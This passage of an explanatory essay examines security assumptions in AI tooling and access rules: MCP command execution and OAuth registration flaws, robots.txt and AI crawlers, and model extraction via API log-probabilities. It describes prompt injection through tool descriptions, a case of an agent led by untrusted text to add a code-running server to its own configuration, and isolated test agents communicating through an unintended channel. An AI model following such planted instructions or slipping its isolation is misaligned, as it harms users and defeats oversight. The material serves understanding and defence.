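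Anthropic's defenders are therefore right about command lists, but their claim that no check could help is too strong. A developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* argued that an attacker who controls both the launch command and the server could move the malicious code into the server. That is true unless somebody inspects the server before verifying it, so most of the protection under a manifest scheme would come from the inspection. MCP's official registry has postponed scanning source code to a later version, and a single inspection wouldn't be enough anyway, because a later update can add malicious code. Users had come to trust an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark over 15 versions before an update began secretly copying their emails to an outside server.

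The claim that MCP gives nobody new power is true on the developer's laptop but false in the web application, where the person filling in the form has no other way to run programs on the company's computer. Blaming the application's developer is reasonable, but a default is what people get when they take no special care, and without special care a form like this lets strangers run programs on the company's computer. "Secure default" therefore describes stdio's original use better than some of its current ones.

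When OX published its findings, MCP's rules already included a safeguard that is easier to adopt and breaks no servers. According to Cantina, a client that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval. This helps with links and registries if users read what they approve. It does little for the web application, where the visitor who supplies the command may be the attacker.

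### When an agent edits the file

Hirschberg mainly argues that MCP is not unusual. Jupyter, a program that data scientists use to run code, has started programs from commands in configuration files since about 2015. The package manager npm runs scripts that package authors supply, and some development environments run a command as soon as the user opens a folder. He ranks MCP's protection as about average. Singling out Anthropic is unfair given this comparison, but the comparison doesn't show that the common practice is safe. Hirschberg himself mentions the Shai-Hulud worm, which used npm's install scripts to spread through more than 795 packages in late 2025.

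He also points out that all these tools assume a person reviews a configuration file before a program acts on it. But AI coding agents can write such files themselves, possibly because of something they have just read on a web page or in a package's documentation. Cantina describes a flaw of this kind in Cursor. An attacker could use untrusted text to get the agent to add a server to the MCP configuration, and the new entry would then run code on the user's machine. The fix stopped the agent from writing to sensitive MCP files without approval.

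Hirschberg recommends the approach used by direnv, a tool that loads settings when a developer enters a folder. When the user approves a file, direnv records a hash of its contents. Any later edit changes the hash, and the user must approve the file again. This restores the missing review whether a person or an agent made the edit. It also interrupts users more often, and people who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

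Agents can undermine assumptions about isolation too: in July 2026, supposedly isolated test agents at OpenAI communicated through a channel not meant for them.

### Clients that register themselves

Remote MCP servers don't start programs on the user's computer, so they depend on a different assumption, about who is asking for access. Many of them use OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on a user's account at another service without learning the password. For an online calendar, it works roughly like this:

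1. The user asks an MCP client to connect to the calendar.
2. The client opens the service's login page in the user's browser and supplies its own identifier and a redirect address, which is where the reply should go.
3. The user logs in and approves the connection, and the service sends a short-lived code to the redirect address.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to later requests.

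If the service sends the authorization code to an attacker's address, the attacker may be able to get the access token. The service therefore needs to know which redirect addresses belong to which client. On the ordinary web, a client's developer usually registers them with the service in advance. That is manageable for a few hundred business partners, but MCP lets a user connect almost any client to almost any server, and the developers of the two have often never heard of each other.

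The first version of MCP, in November 2024, didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone, which reflected its origins as a tool for local use. The March 2025 version introduced OAuth and recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself with the server while connecting. This saves developers from registering clients by hand, but anyone can send a registration request and choose the name and redirect address in it. Registration used to be a chance to find out who a client's developer was, and making it automatic removed that check.

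*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company that had intended it for internal use. It gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

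Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration. After removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test, the researchers examined 119 in detail. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had one in dynamic registration. Many of the 325 flaws they found could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account.

The 96.6% figure applies only to a sample of 119 servers, which Zhou and colleagues selected because they support dynamic registration. The sample makes up about 1.5% of the live servers the researchers found. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, which may have been better defended than the rest. The result is strong evidence that developers find dynamic registration hard to implement safely, but it doesn't show how common the flaw is among all MCP servers.

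MCP's maintainers had reached a similar view of the method. Bucknall and colleagues report that it seemed to demand too much of server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly. Since November 2025 the specification has preferred client ID metadata documents. The client's identifier is now a web address, such as `https://app.example.com/client.json`, where its developer publishes a document listing the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. The server fetches the document, checks that the identifier in it exactly matches the address, and rejects any redirect address that isn't listed.

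The new method ties a client's identity to control of a web domain, which is harder to fake than a name in a form. It works less well for desktop applications, whose redirect addresses usually point to the user's own computer. Another program on that computer could present the same public identifier, and the server might not be able to tell the two apart.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it for compatibility. Clients should first try any details they registered in advance, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and ask the user as a last resort. This order guides honest clients, but attackers can ignore it and send requests straight to the dynamic registration address for as long as a server accepts them. A server with flawed dynamic registration therefore gains little from supporting metadata documents until its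 operator fixes or disables dynamic registration. As with HTTPS, operators have little reason to switch just because a better method exists.

The July 2026 version also tightened the rules for clients that still use the old method. These clients must state whether they are web or desktop applications, and they must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server (the program that handles logins and issues tokens) with another. The Agentic AI Foundation also says that clients must check which server issued an authorisation response when the response includes that information.

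### Optional clauses

The words SHOULD and MAY can also create security assumptions, because one developer may rely on a recommendation that another has ignored. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 specification of MCP. Only 59 (21.5%) were requirements for every implementation, while 78 were requirements under certain conditions, such as when a server uses web requests, and 138 were recommendations or options.

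Yang and colleagues describe 78.5% of the clauses as optional, but that figure includes conditional requirements, which bind every implementation that meets the condition. About half is a fairer figure. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since a server whose tools never change doesn't need to send change notices.

The researchers then looked for clauses that MCP's ten official SDKs failed to implement. They converted each SDK into a common description of which functions it calls under which conditions, and used a language model to judge whether the relevant code carried out each clause. They reported 1,270 omissions and classed 1,265 as potentially exploitable, because an attacker might gain control over the content or timing of a message. They estimated that about 14% of the reported omissions, or roughly 180, were false alarms. The test for exploitability also seems too broad, since it ruled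 out only five omissions. Replies from MCP's maintainers are better evidence that many of the problems are real. Yang and colleagues submitted 26 randomly chosen reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20. The maintainers also invited the researchers to contribute their tool to MCP's planned conformance tests.

Yang and colleagues' main example is a notice that a server SHOULD send when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK sends it, but the Python SDK did not. They argue that a malicious server built with the Python SDK could change its tool descriptions without alerting the client. But the notice can't protect clients from a malicious server, because the server's operator could also switch it off in the TypeScript version.

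The difference between the SDKs matters more for how people write clients. A developer who has tested a client only with TypeScript servers may reasonably assume that no notice means nothing has changed. That assumption is false for a Python server, even if its operator is honest. A client can avoid relying on the notice by saving the descriptions the user approved, comparing them with the current ones and asking for approval again if they differ, much as direnv does with files.

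### Tool descriptions as instructions

A changed tool description can do harm because the model processes it as part of the same text as the user's request. Template markers and training can make a model more likely to favour the user's words over those of the tool's author, but they don't guarantee it. Prompt injection is when a model follows instructions in text from an untrusted source. It is also called tool poisoning when the text is a tool's description.

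In the earlier weather example, if the tool's author adds one sentence to its description telling the model to recommend a particular brand of umbrella whenever rain is likely, users may get advertising in their forecasts without knowing why. The message format is still correct, the server hasn't broken into anything, and the protocol requires the author to write a description.

Malicious instructions in tool descriptions were a small risk when developers wrote their own tools or got them from colleagues. In an open registry, the author may be a stranger whose interests conflict with the user's. Users can no longer assume the author has good motives, and nothing in a description reliably reveals them. Removing every instruction from descriptions wouldn't work, because descriptions are meant to influence which tool the model chooses.

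One server can also affect how the model uses another server's tools. MCP keeps servers apart, but the host pools their tool descriptions in one list for the model. Text from a weather server can therefore influence how the model uses an email tool, even though the weather server has no access to the email. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which documents a product for managing passwords and other secrets, warns that a malicious server can override a trusted server's tools. It also warns that a tool's description can change after the user has approved the tool, which comparing saved descriptions would catch.

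Better authentication would help less against misleading tool descriptions than it does with client registration. It can show who wrote a description and whether someone altered it in transit, but an authenticated author can still write a misleading one. The Model Context Protocol security group's work includes proof of a server's identity, which would at least make it harder to pass off a copy of a well-known server as the original. The official registry has postponed both source-code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning. The specification requires that users understand and consent to all data access, which is hard for someone who has connected 20 tools and never seen their descriptions.

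Bucknall and colleagues compare prompt injection to phishing, which uses email but exploits a weakness in the reader. They add that people's susceptibility to scams changes little over time, while developers replace AI models every few months. A new model may resist a misleading tool description that fooled the old one, or follow one that the old one ignored. A developer who has tested a set of tools for prompt injection with one version of a model therefore needs to test them again with the next, even if the descriptions have not changed.

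## Access rules applied to users they were not written for

Several of the failures above began with a program that couldn't identify who was asking it to act. An access standard is a shared rule or protocol that sets who or what may access a model, a tool or a body of data, and on what terms. A complete standard has to establish who is asking, for what purpose, and with whose authority. A pharmacist establishes all three when a young man collects his grandmother's heart pills. The grandson gives his own name and has her prescription, and the pharmacist knows what the pills are for.

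Most of the access rules that now apply to AI systems were written when a visitor was either a search engine's crawler or a person at a keyboard. The rules could leave some questions out because the answers were obvious then.

### A file addressed to crawlers

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and follows their links to find more. In 1994 the Dutch software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that site owners publish a short text file, robots.txt, with instructions for crawlers. Some crawlers of the time swamped small servers with requests, downloaded the same files repeatedly, or set off programs that had side effects, such as recording a vote. A rule in the file names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should avoid:

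```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A site's robots.txt file can name GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and ask it to stay away from the whole site. An asterisk in place of the name addresses every crawler without a rule of its own. The IETF published the format as a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022 and warned in it that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) likewise describes robots.txt as a voluntary arrangement that its designers never intended as a security tool or a legal framework.

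For years crawlers had little need to state their purpose, because the ones that mattered most to site owners worked for search engines, which sent visitors in return. AI companies send far fewer. By mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler was fetching about 73,000 pages for every visitor it referred, according to Cloudflare figures cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026). Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and sells them protection against crawlers. Search engines may also be sending fewer visitors. Pew Research Center recorded the searches of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of paid access for agents, reports these figures and adds that Pew does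 not claim the summaries caused the difference.

Many site owners want to allow search and refuse training, but rules that name individual crawlers are a poor way to do this. One crawler can serve several purposes. Googlebot, for example, gathers pages for both ordinary search results and the AI summaries above them. Many crawlers also share a purpose, so an owner who objects to training has to list every company's crawler and add new ones as they appear. A crawler's name also doesn't show how the pages it collects will be used. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, collects pages for anyone to use, and people have used its copies to train language models, study online censorship and detect phishing. An owner who blocks Common Crawl to keep a site out of training data also removes it from that research.

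Robots.txt also doesn't make clear who has authority over the content. If a newspaper publishes a freelance photographer's picture, the newspaper controls the robots.txt rules for it, whatever the photographer wants. The file doesn't show private contracts either. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* compared publishers' files on 14 July 2026 with their known AI deals. El País belongs to a group that has a partnership with the AI search company Perplexity, yet its robots.txt blocked PerplexityBot. The two companies presumably know what they agreed, but a third party reading the file would conclude that the newspaper refuses Perplexity access.

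### How many sites refuse, and who complies

The best-known count of refusals, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 14,000 web domains whose text appears in widely used training datasets. In April 2023, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers applied to almost none of the text in those datasets. By April 2024, they applied to more than 5% of it, and to more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites (recounted in *terms.txt*).

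More recent figures show that about 17% of sites using Cloudflare refuse AI training, while under 1% refuse search (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). The gap suggests that owners care a great deal about whether their content is used for training or for search. Some of the 17% may not have chosen to refuse, however, because a month earlier Cloudflare had made refusal the default for sites funded by advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*).

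*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots complied less as site owners' instructions became stricter, from a request to slow down to a total ban. Search-marketing firms' crawlers complied best, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. The AI bots' compliance surprised the researchers because press reports had accused AI companies of ignoring robots.txt. Under a total ban, the researchers scored each bot by the share of its requests that were for robots.txt itself, so a perfectly obedient bot would score 1. A bot can therefore raise its score by checking the file more often. If two bots each take one forbidden page, the one that checks the file nine times scores 0.9 and the one that checks it once scores 0.5.

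Names are also easy to fake. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that AI bots complied moderately well and that some apparent violations came from other programs using the bots' names.

The share of a crawler's requests that go to robots.txt doesn't measure compliance, because a crawler can read the file once and then follow it while fetching thousands of pages. Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* reported that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' sites in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. Digiday took this as a sign that crawlers rarely check the file, but 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million, or up to 1,000 checks per site per day on average.

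The larger gap may be in what counts as a crawler. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Perplexity all say in their documentation that their assistants may bypass robots.txt when they fetch a page at a user's request. SPUR, a coalition of news publishers, complained about this in a letter reported in Press Gazette's *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks*. Anthropic says its equivalent, Claude-User, obeys robots.txt.

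The exemption has some merit, because a blind reader who asks an assistant to read out an article is doing what a sighted reader does with a browser, and browsers have never consulted robots.txt. But a user can also ask for a summary of ten newspapers every morning. After the first day, the program fetches the pages with no person present, and if a million users make the same request, the newspapers together receive ten million automated visits a day. SPUR wants robots.txt to govern all machine use, including summarising and translating, which would also cover the blind reader's request.

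### Adding a purpose to the file

Website owners and companies have proposed many ways to specify more than a crawler's name. Google's 2023 workaround, Google-Extended, looks like a crawler's name in robots.txt, but no crawler uses it. A site that disallows it refuses certain uses of pages that Google's ordinary crawlers have already collected. Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy is a notice, placed in robots.txt as a comment, that makes compliance a condition of accessing the site.

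| Addition | What a site can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| llms.txt | Which pages an AI system would do best to read | Any permission or refusal |
| Google-Extended | Refusal of Gemini training and of some live retrieval | Other companies, and a way to refuse only one of the two |
| Content Signals | Yes or no to search, AI input and AI training | A way to make a crawler accept the conditions |
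| Really Simple Licensing | That a crawler should pay, and how much | A way to make it pay |
| `__usage_ai-training` | Yes or no to training, folder by folder | Search and live retrieval |

*terms.txt* calls llms.txt and several similar files "declarations with nothing behind them", and the description fits most of these access rules. They may still have legal consequences. For example, companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to respecting machine-readable refusals.

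The IETF's AI Preferences working group has been trying since early 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary, and has struggled most with the definitions. By autumn 2025 the group's final review had failed, and the chairs admitted in their IETF slides that they had not realised how strongly people disagreed. By March 2026, according to IETF minutes, the group had removed many of the contentious terms. Participants worried that a site refusing AI training might disappear from search results, since nearly all search now uses AI internally, and that the preferences might interfere with technology for disabled people.

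The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) keeps only two categories and warns that even these don't yet have consensus. "AI model training" means using something to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. "Search" means using it in an application that mainly directs people to the original, with a link, and excludes summaries. Permission for search includes permission to train models, provided that the models and their outputs are used only for search.

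These definitions depend on what a company will do later. Suppose a cookery site allows search but refuses AI training, and a search company trains a ranking model on it, which the rules permit. Two years later, an engineer starts building a chatbot from the model's weights. The company has now broken the site's stated preference, even though the crawler behaved correctly and nobody had a chatbot in mind at the time. A preference based on purpose is better than one based on a name, but it only works if the company keeps track of each page's conditions for as long as it keeps anything made from that page.

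On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal that would let a site refuse AI training by every participating company with one group of rules in robots.txt. The site addresses the rules to an imaginary crawler called `__usage_ai-training`, using `Disallow: /` to refuse training and a line such as `Allow: /press-kit/` to make an exception. Many existing crawlers can already parse these rules. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support, with start dates ranging from immediately to some time in 2027.

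Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposed opt-out has no standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and more than 1,000 are submitted each year. It may still become a de facto standard because of who supports it. Alex Springer of SPUR told Digiday that the companies supporting it were using their combined influence to bypass the IETF's public process, and objected that the scheme treats silence as consent to training. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*, a rule addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk never counts as a training preference. A site that has asked every crawler to stay out has therefore still not refused training if its pages reach an AI company some other way.

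Companies will also interpret the line differently. Google will treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site addresses that name separately. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, in which an AI system looks up pages while answering, so a museum that objects to training but would like Gemini to cite its opening hours can't get both from Google. Microsoft separates the two, but after 1 March 2027 it will stop treating two older tags as refusals of training and grounding. An owner who added those tags years ago and no longer maintains the site will then lose the refusal.

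Even if every crawler complied with the token, they could all still visit the site. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* quotes the draft as saying that the token "is not a directive for crawling behavior". The token therefore doesn't help a small site that AI crawlers are overloading, which was the problem Koster started with.

### Agents that use other people's logins

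An assistant can usually read news pages without a login, but to shop it needs an account, and it normally uses its user's. Comet, a browser from Perplexity, includes an assistant that can find and order products on Amazon. It sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

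When a customer asks an AI assistant to reorder cat food, Amazon receives requests from the customer's own computer, in the customer's logged-in session. From the session, Amazon can tell whose account is in use, but not whether the customer or the assistant is clicking, or whether the customer wanted this order. The assistant can also do anything the account allows, including using the saved card and viewing the order history, though it only needs to buy one bag of cat food. OAuth, described in the previous section, can grant a narrower permission, but only where a site has built an interface that accepts it.

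Websites have traditionally identified software by the user-agent string, a line in each request that names the browser or crawler, but any program can send any string. Since 2025 an IETF working group has been developing Web Bot Auth, a stronger method that uses digital signatures.

1. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
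2. The agent signs each request with the private key and states where to find the public one. The signature covers the destination and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it at another site or much later.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A match shows that the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The method is easiest for agents that run on the operator's own servers. A key shipped inside a browser on the customer's computer could be copied, so the operator would have to sign each request centrally or issue separate keys.

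A valid signature shows who operates an agent. It doesn't show whether a customer asked for the purchase, or whether the agent is comparing prices or copying the catalogue. Signatures may also hurt honest agents, because a site can use them to block those agents, as Amazon would like to do, or to admit only agents with keys from a few large companies. A student who writes a script to check when a sold-out textbook is back in stock can also publish a key, but the shop has no particular reason to trust it.

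### Amazon and Perplexity

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products would not be authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It said the assistant entered customers' accounts covertly and created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real aim was to keep its customers from using Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily banned the assistant from Amazon's site.

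Amazon could draw on a 2016 precedent from Facebook's case against Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. Under that rule, the third party needs permission from both the user and the platform. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied the rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

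On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It held that when a customer directs the assistant on Amazon, it is "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had accessed its computers without authorization. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as technically correct because users operate the tool.

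Amazon lost only the temporary ban, although Press Gazette wrote that it had lost its lawsuit. The case could still go ahead in the district court, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains, and Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit later in August to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The decision concerned hacking laws and didn't require Amazon to make its site work for agents. It also leaves a harder case open, because Comet runs on the customer's machine, whereas some agents use a browser on the AI company's servers. If such an agent logs in with a customer's password, the AI company's computers contact Amazon directly, and it is less obvious that only the customer has "accessed" the site.

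The ban would have taken away customers' choice of who shops for them. The court thought this mattered, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes it as saying that the ban "would impair consumer choice". For someone who finds a crowded shopping page hard to see or use, an AI assistant may be the only practical way to shop without another person's help.

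### Interfaces built for agents

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues against having agents use pages designed for people. An agent that works from screenshots can't see what is inside a closed menu. One that reads the page's underlying code can, but the code can exceed a million tokens, so at $2 per million tokens a task with 20 steps would cost about $40. Ordinary APIs are cheaper but usually offer fewer functions than the website, and an agent with a powerful API key may skip safeguards such as a password prompt.

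Lù and colleagues propose an "agentic web interface", which would give an agent a compact description of the page and a set of permitted actions. A shop might let an agent search, sort and fill a basket but require the customer to confirm payment. Queues for agents could stop them from slowing the site for everyone else. They offer no prototype because they think site developers, users and researchers should work out the design together.

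Bandara and colleagues go further on authority, arguing that an agent should inherit the access rights of the person it represents. In each request, the agent would declare its identity, the person it represents and its intent, and sites would limit how fast it makes requests instead of blocking it. This would protect the customer with the cat food. But people got open access to the web partly because one person can read only so many pages. Someone who runs 50 agents can read far more, so a site would have to apply one limit to all 50 together, which it can do only if it knows that they belong to the same person. The scheme would therefore require people to identify themselves to sites they can now browse anonymously. Sites could also rely on a declaration of intent only if whoever wrote it was honest.

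A separate interface also needs somebody to pay for it. An airline that earns money from each ticket may be happy to sell to agents. A newspaper or shop that depends on people noticing advertisements has little reason to build an interface for agents, which won't see them. A company could also offer agents less than it offers people, for example by leaving out the cheapest fares. Users could avoid this only if their agents could still use the ordinary site.

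### Subscriptions in somebody else's software

AI companies have the same difficulties when they control access to their own models. They mainly sell API access to developers by the token and subscriptions to individuals, who pay a flat monthly fee to use the company's own applications. When a subscriber logs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program receives an OAuth token that it attaches to later requests. Developers of other agent software, such as the open-source OpenCode, worked out how to use the same login and make their requests resemble Claude Code's.

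The token showed that the request came from a paying subscriber but did not reliably show which program had sent it. The flat price depended on which program was used. An agent that runs 24 hours a day can use the model eight times as much as a person who codes for three hours a day, for the same fee, up to the plan's limit.

In January 2026 Anthropic began rejecting subscription tokens from software that imitated Claude Code. A staff member said these tools produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data Anthropic needed to help users when something went wrong. In April Anthropic said subscriptions would no longer cover use through outside agent software such as OpenClaw, though subscribers could pay for that use separately. OpenAI had done the opposite in January, letting people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode.

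After the restriction, Anthropic's customers could still use their preferred software through the API, but no longer at the subscription price. That matters most to people who used the service no more heavily than other subscribers, such as a programmer who worked the same three hours but preferred OpenCode's display. Anthropic could have relied on usage limits, which apply to heavy users whatever program they run. However, a flat fee is affordable partly because most subscribers stay well below their limit, and automated software makes the limit easy to reach. Banning programs by name is simpler, but as with robots.txt, a name only roughly indicates how a program behaves, and other software can use the same name.

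### What output probabilities gave away

A legitimate customer can sometimes learn something the provider never meant to reveal. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens and let customers boost or suppress chosen tokens. Developers use both features for ordinary purposes, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used them to recover part of a model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

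In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers, x, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wx.

The list x might have 2,048 entries, while z has one score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns of W, whatever the prompt. If someone collects 3,000 complete lists, only about 2,048 of them will be independent. That reveals the length of x, or the model's hidden dimension, which companies often keep secret. Further calculation gives W itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

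The API didn't supply complete lists of scores. But if a customer added the same large boost to five tokens, they became the top five and the API reported their log-probabilities. Since the boost was equal, the differences between the reported values matched those between the original scores. By keeping one token in every group of five and changing the other four, the customer could find how every token in the vocabulary scored relative to that one.

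For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and showed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. One layer is not enough to run a copy of a model, but it was more than OpenAI had meant to disclose, and the requests broke none of the interface's rules.

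They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped letting users combine boosts with reported probabilities. The combination also had legitimate uses. A housing charity that sorts letters into "repairs", "rent" and "other" could boost those three words, compare their probabilities, and send the doubtful letters to a person. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found much the same leak in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), and suggested that customers could use it to detect when a provider had changed a model without telling them. An API that withholds probabilities altogether also prevents the one-letter monitoring test described earlier.

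### Training on a rival's answers

A model's answers can be more useful than its probabilities for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples for less than $500, then fine-tuned a small Meta model on them. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than the Meta model had. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and the Stanford team cited this among its reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic research.

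An access rule can't easily enforce a ban on distillation, because a request made for distillation may be identical to any other. A student and a rival company can both ask for a worked solution to the same equation and differ only in what they do with the answer. Like the publishers whose pages they crawl, AI companies want to let people read something without letting them train on it.

Providers can look for patterns across many requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three and made the attribution itself, so the figures are best read as an accusation. If they are right, each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy individual could produce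 in a few weeks, so checking each account separately would have missed most of this activity.

Providers have also reduced what they show users. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. The full text would be valuable training material for a rival. It would also help researchers study how such models fail, and help a developer whose tax assistant gives a wrong answer find the mistake, but the summary may leave out the step they need.

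The contractual ban is narrower in principle, since it covers only competing models, but it is hard to say what competes with a general-purpose product. The firm that makes the letting agents' assistant might want to train a small, cheap model on a year of the assistant's answers about tenancy law. That model wouldn't rival ChatGPT, but it would replace some of what the firm now buys from OpenAI. Since October 2024, OpenAI has offered a service for training its smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones, so the firm can use the technique as long as it remains a customer.

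## Safety properties outside the conditions they were tested in

The letting-software firm's small model might explain tenancy law as well as the large model whose answers it was trained on, but it might not refuse the same requests, because a year of ordinary answers contains few refusals. If the large model's developer had tested it and found that it refuses to help a landlord harass a tenant, the firm couldn't assume that its own model would also refuse, even if the two gave identical advice about deposits.

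### A relation between a model and its conditions

A safety property is a claim that a model or system avoids a given harm under stated conditions of use. The conditions include the inputs, the tools the model can call, the surrounding software (such as the system prompt and any filters) and the weights, which fine-tuning and compression both change. In symbols, the claim is

P(harm | D, T, S, w) ≤ ε,

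where D is the mix of inputs, T the tools, S the surrounding software, w the weights and ε the highest failure rate the claim allows. Changing any of the four conditions produces a different claim, which may also be true but needs its own evidence. Drivers are used to this. A car that stops within 40 metres on a dry road may need far more in snow, and nobody concludes that the dry-road test was wrong.

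Testers can only sample the conditions in which a model will be used. If the model handles about 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of requests of that kind. If all 3,000 were in English, the result doesn't justify the same confidence about requests in Welsh.

A low failure rate matters more for an agent, because one job can take hundreds of calls. If a model fails on 0.1% of calls and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a 200-call job is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

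Failures are rarely independent, though. Dependence leaves the average at 0.2 failures per job but changes how the failures are spread across jobs. If failures always occur together, one job in 1,000 fails on all 200 calls and the other 999 have no failures. If no job has more than one failure, 20% of jobs have one. The 18% figure is therefore close to the largest share of jobs that could be affected, but it doesn't show how many calls can fail in a single job.

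Dependence often comes from a condition that nobody recorded. If the letting agents' assistant never fails in English, fails on 10% of calls in Welsh, and receives 1% of its calls in Welsh, its average failure rate is 0.1%. An agency in Kent that works in English would never see a failure, while one in Gwynedd that works in Welsh would almost certainly see several in every 200-call job.

Measured success rates for prompt injection vary in a similar way. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, each attack would almost certainly have succeeded by then, so some situations must have been much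 harder to attack than others.

### From chat to tool calls

Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in conversation. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025) tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in chat still refuses them when it controls a web browser. It used 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a browser version. One chat version asks for an email persuading someone to reveal a Social Security number, and the browser version adds an address to write to. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Browser agents running Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted far fewer, at 11% and 10%.

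Kumar and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why models were less safe as agents than as chatbots. The first was input length, since agents process much longer inputs. The researchers put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, but only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably less safe. The second was access to tools, but giving the chatbots dummy tools made little difference. The researchers suspect that refusal training included too few examples of agents at work.

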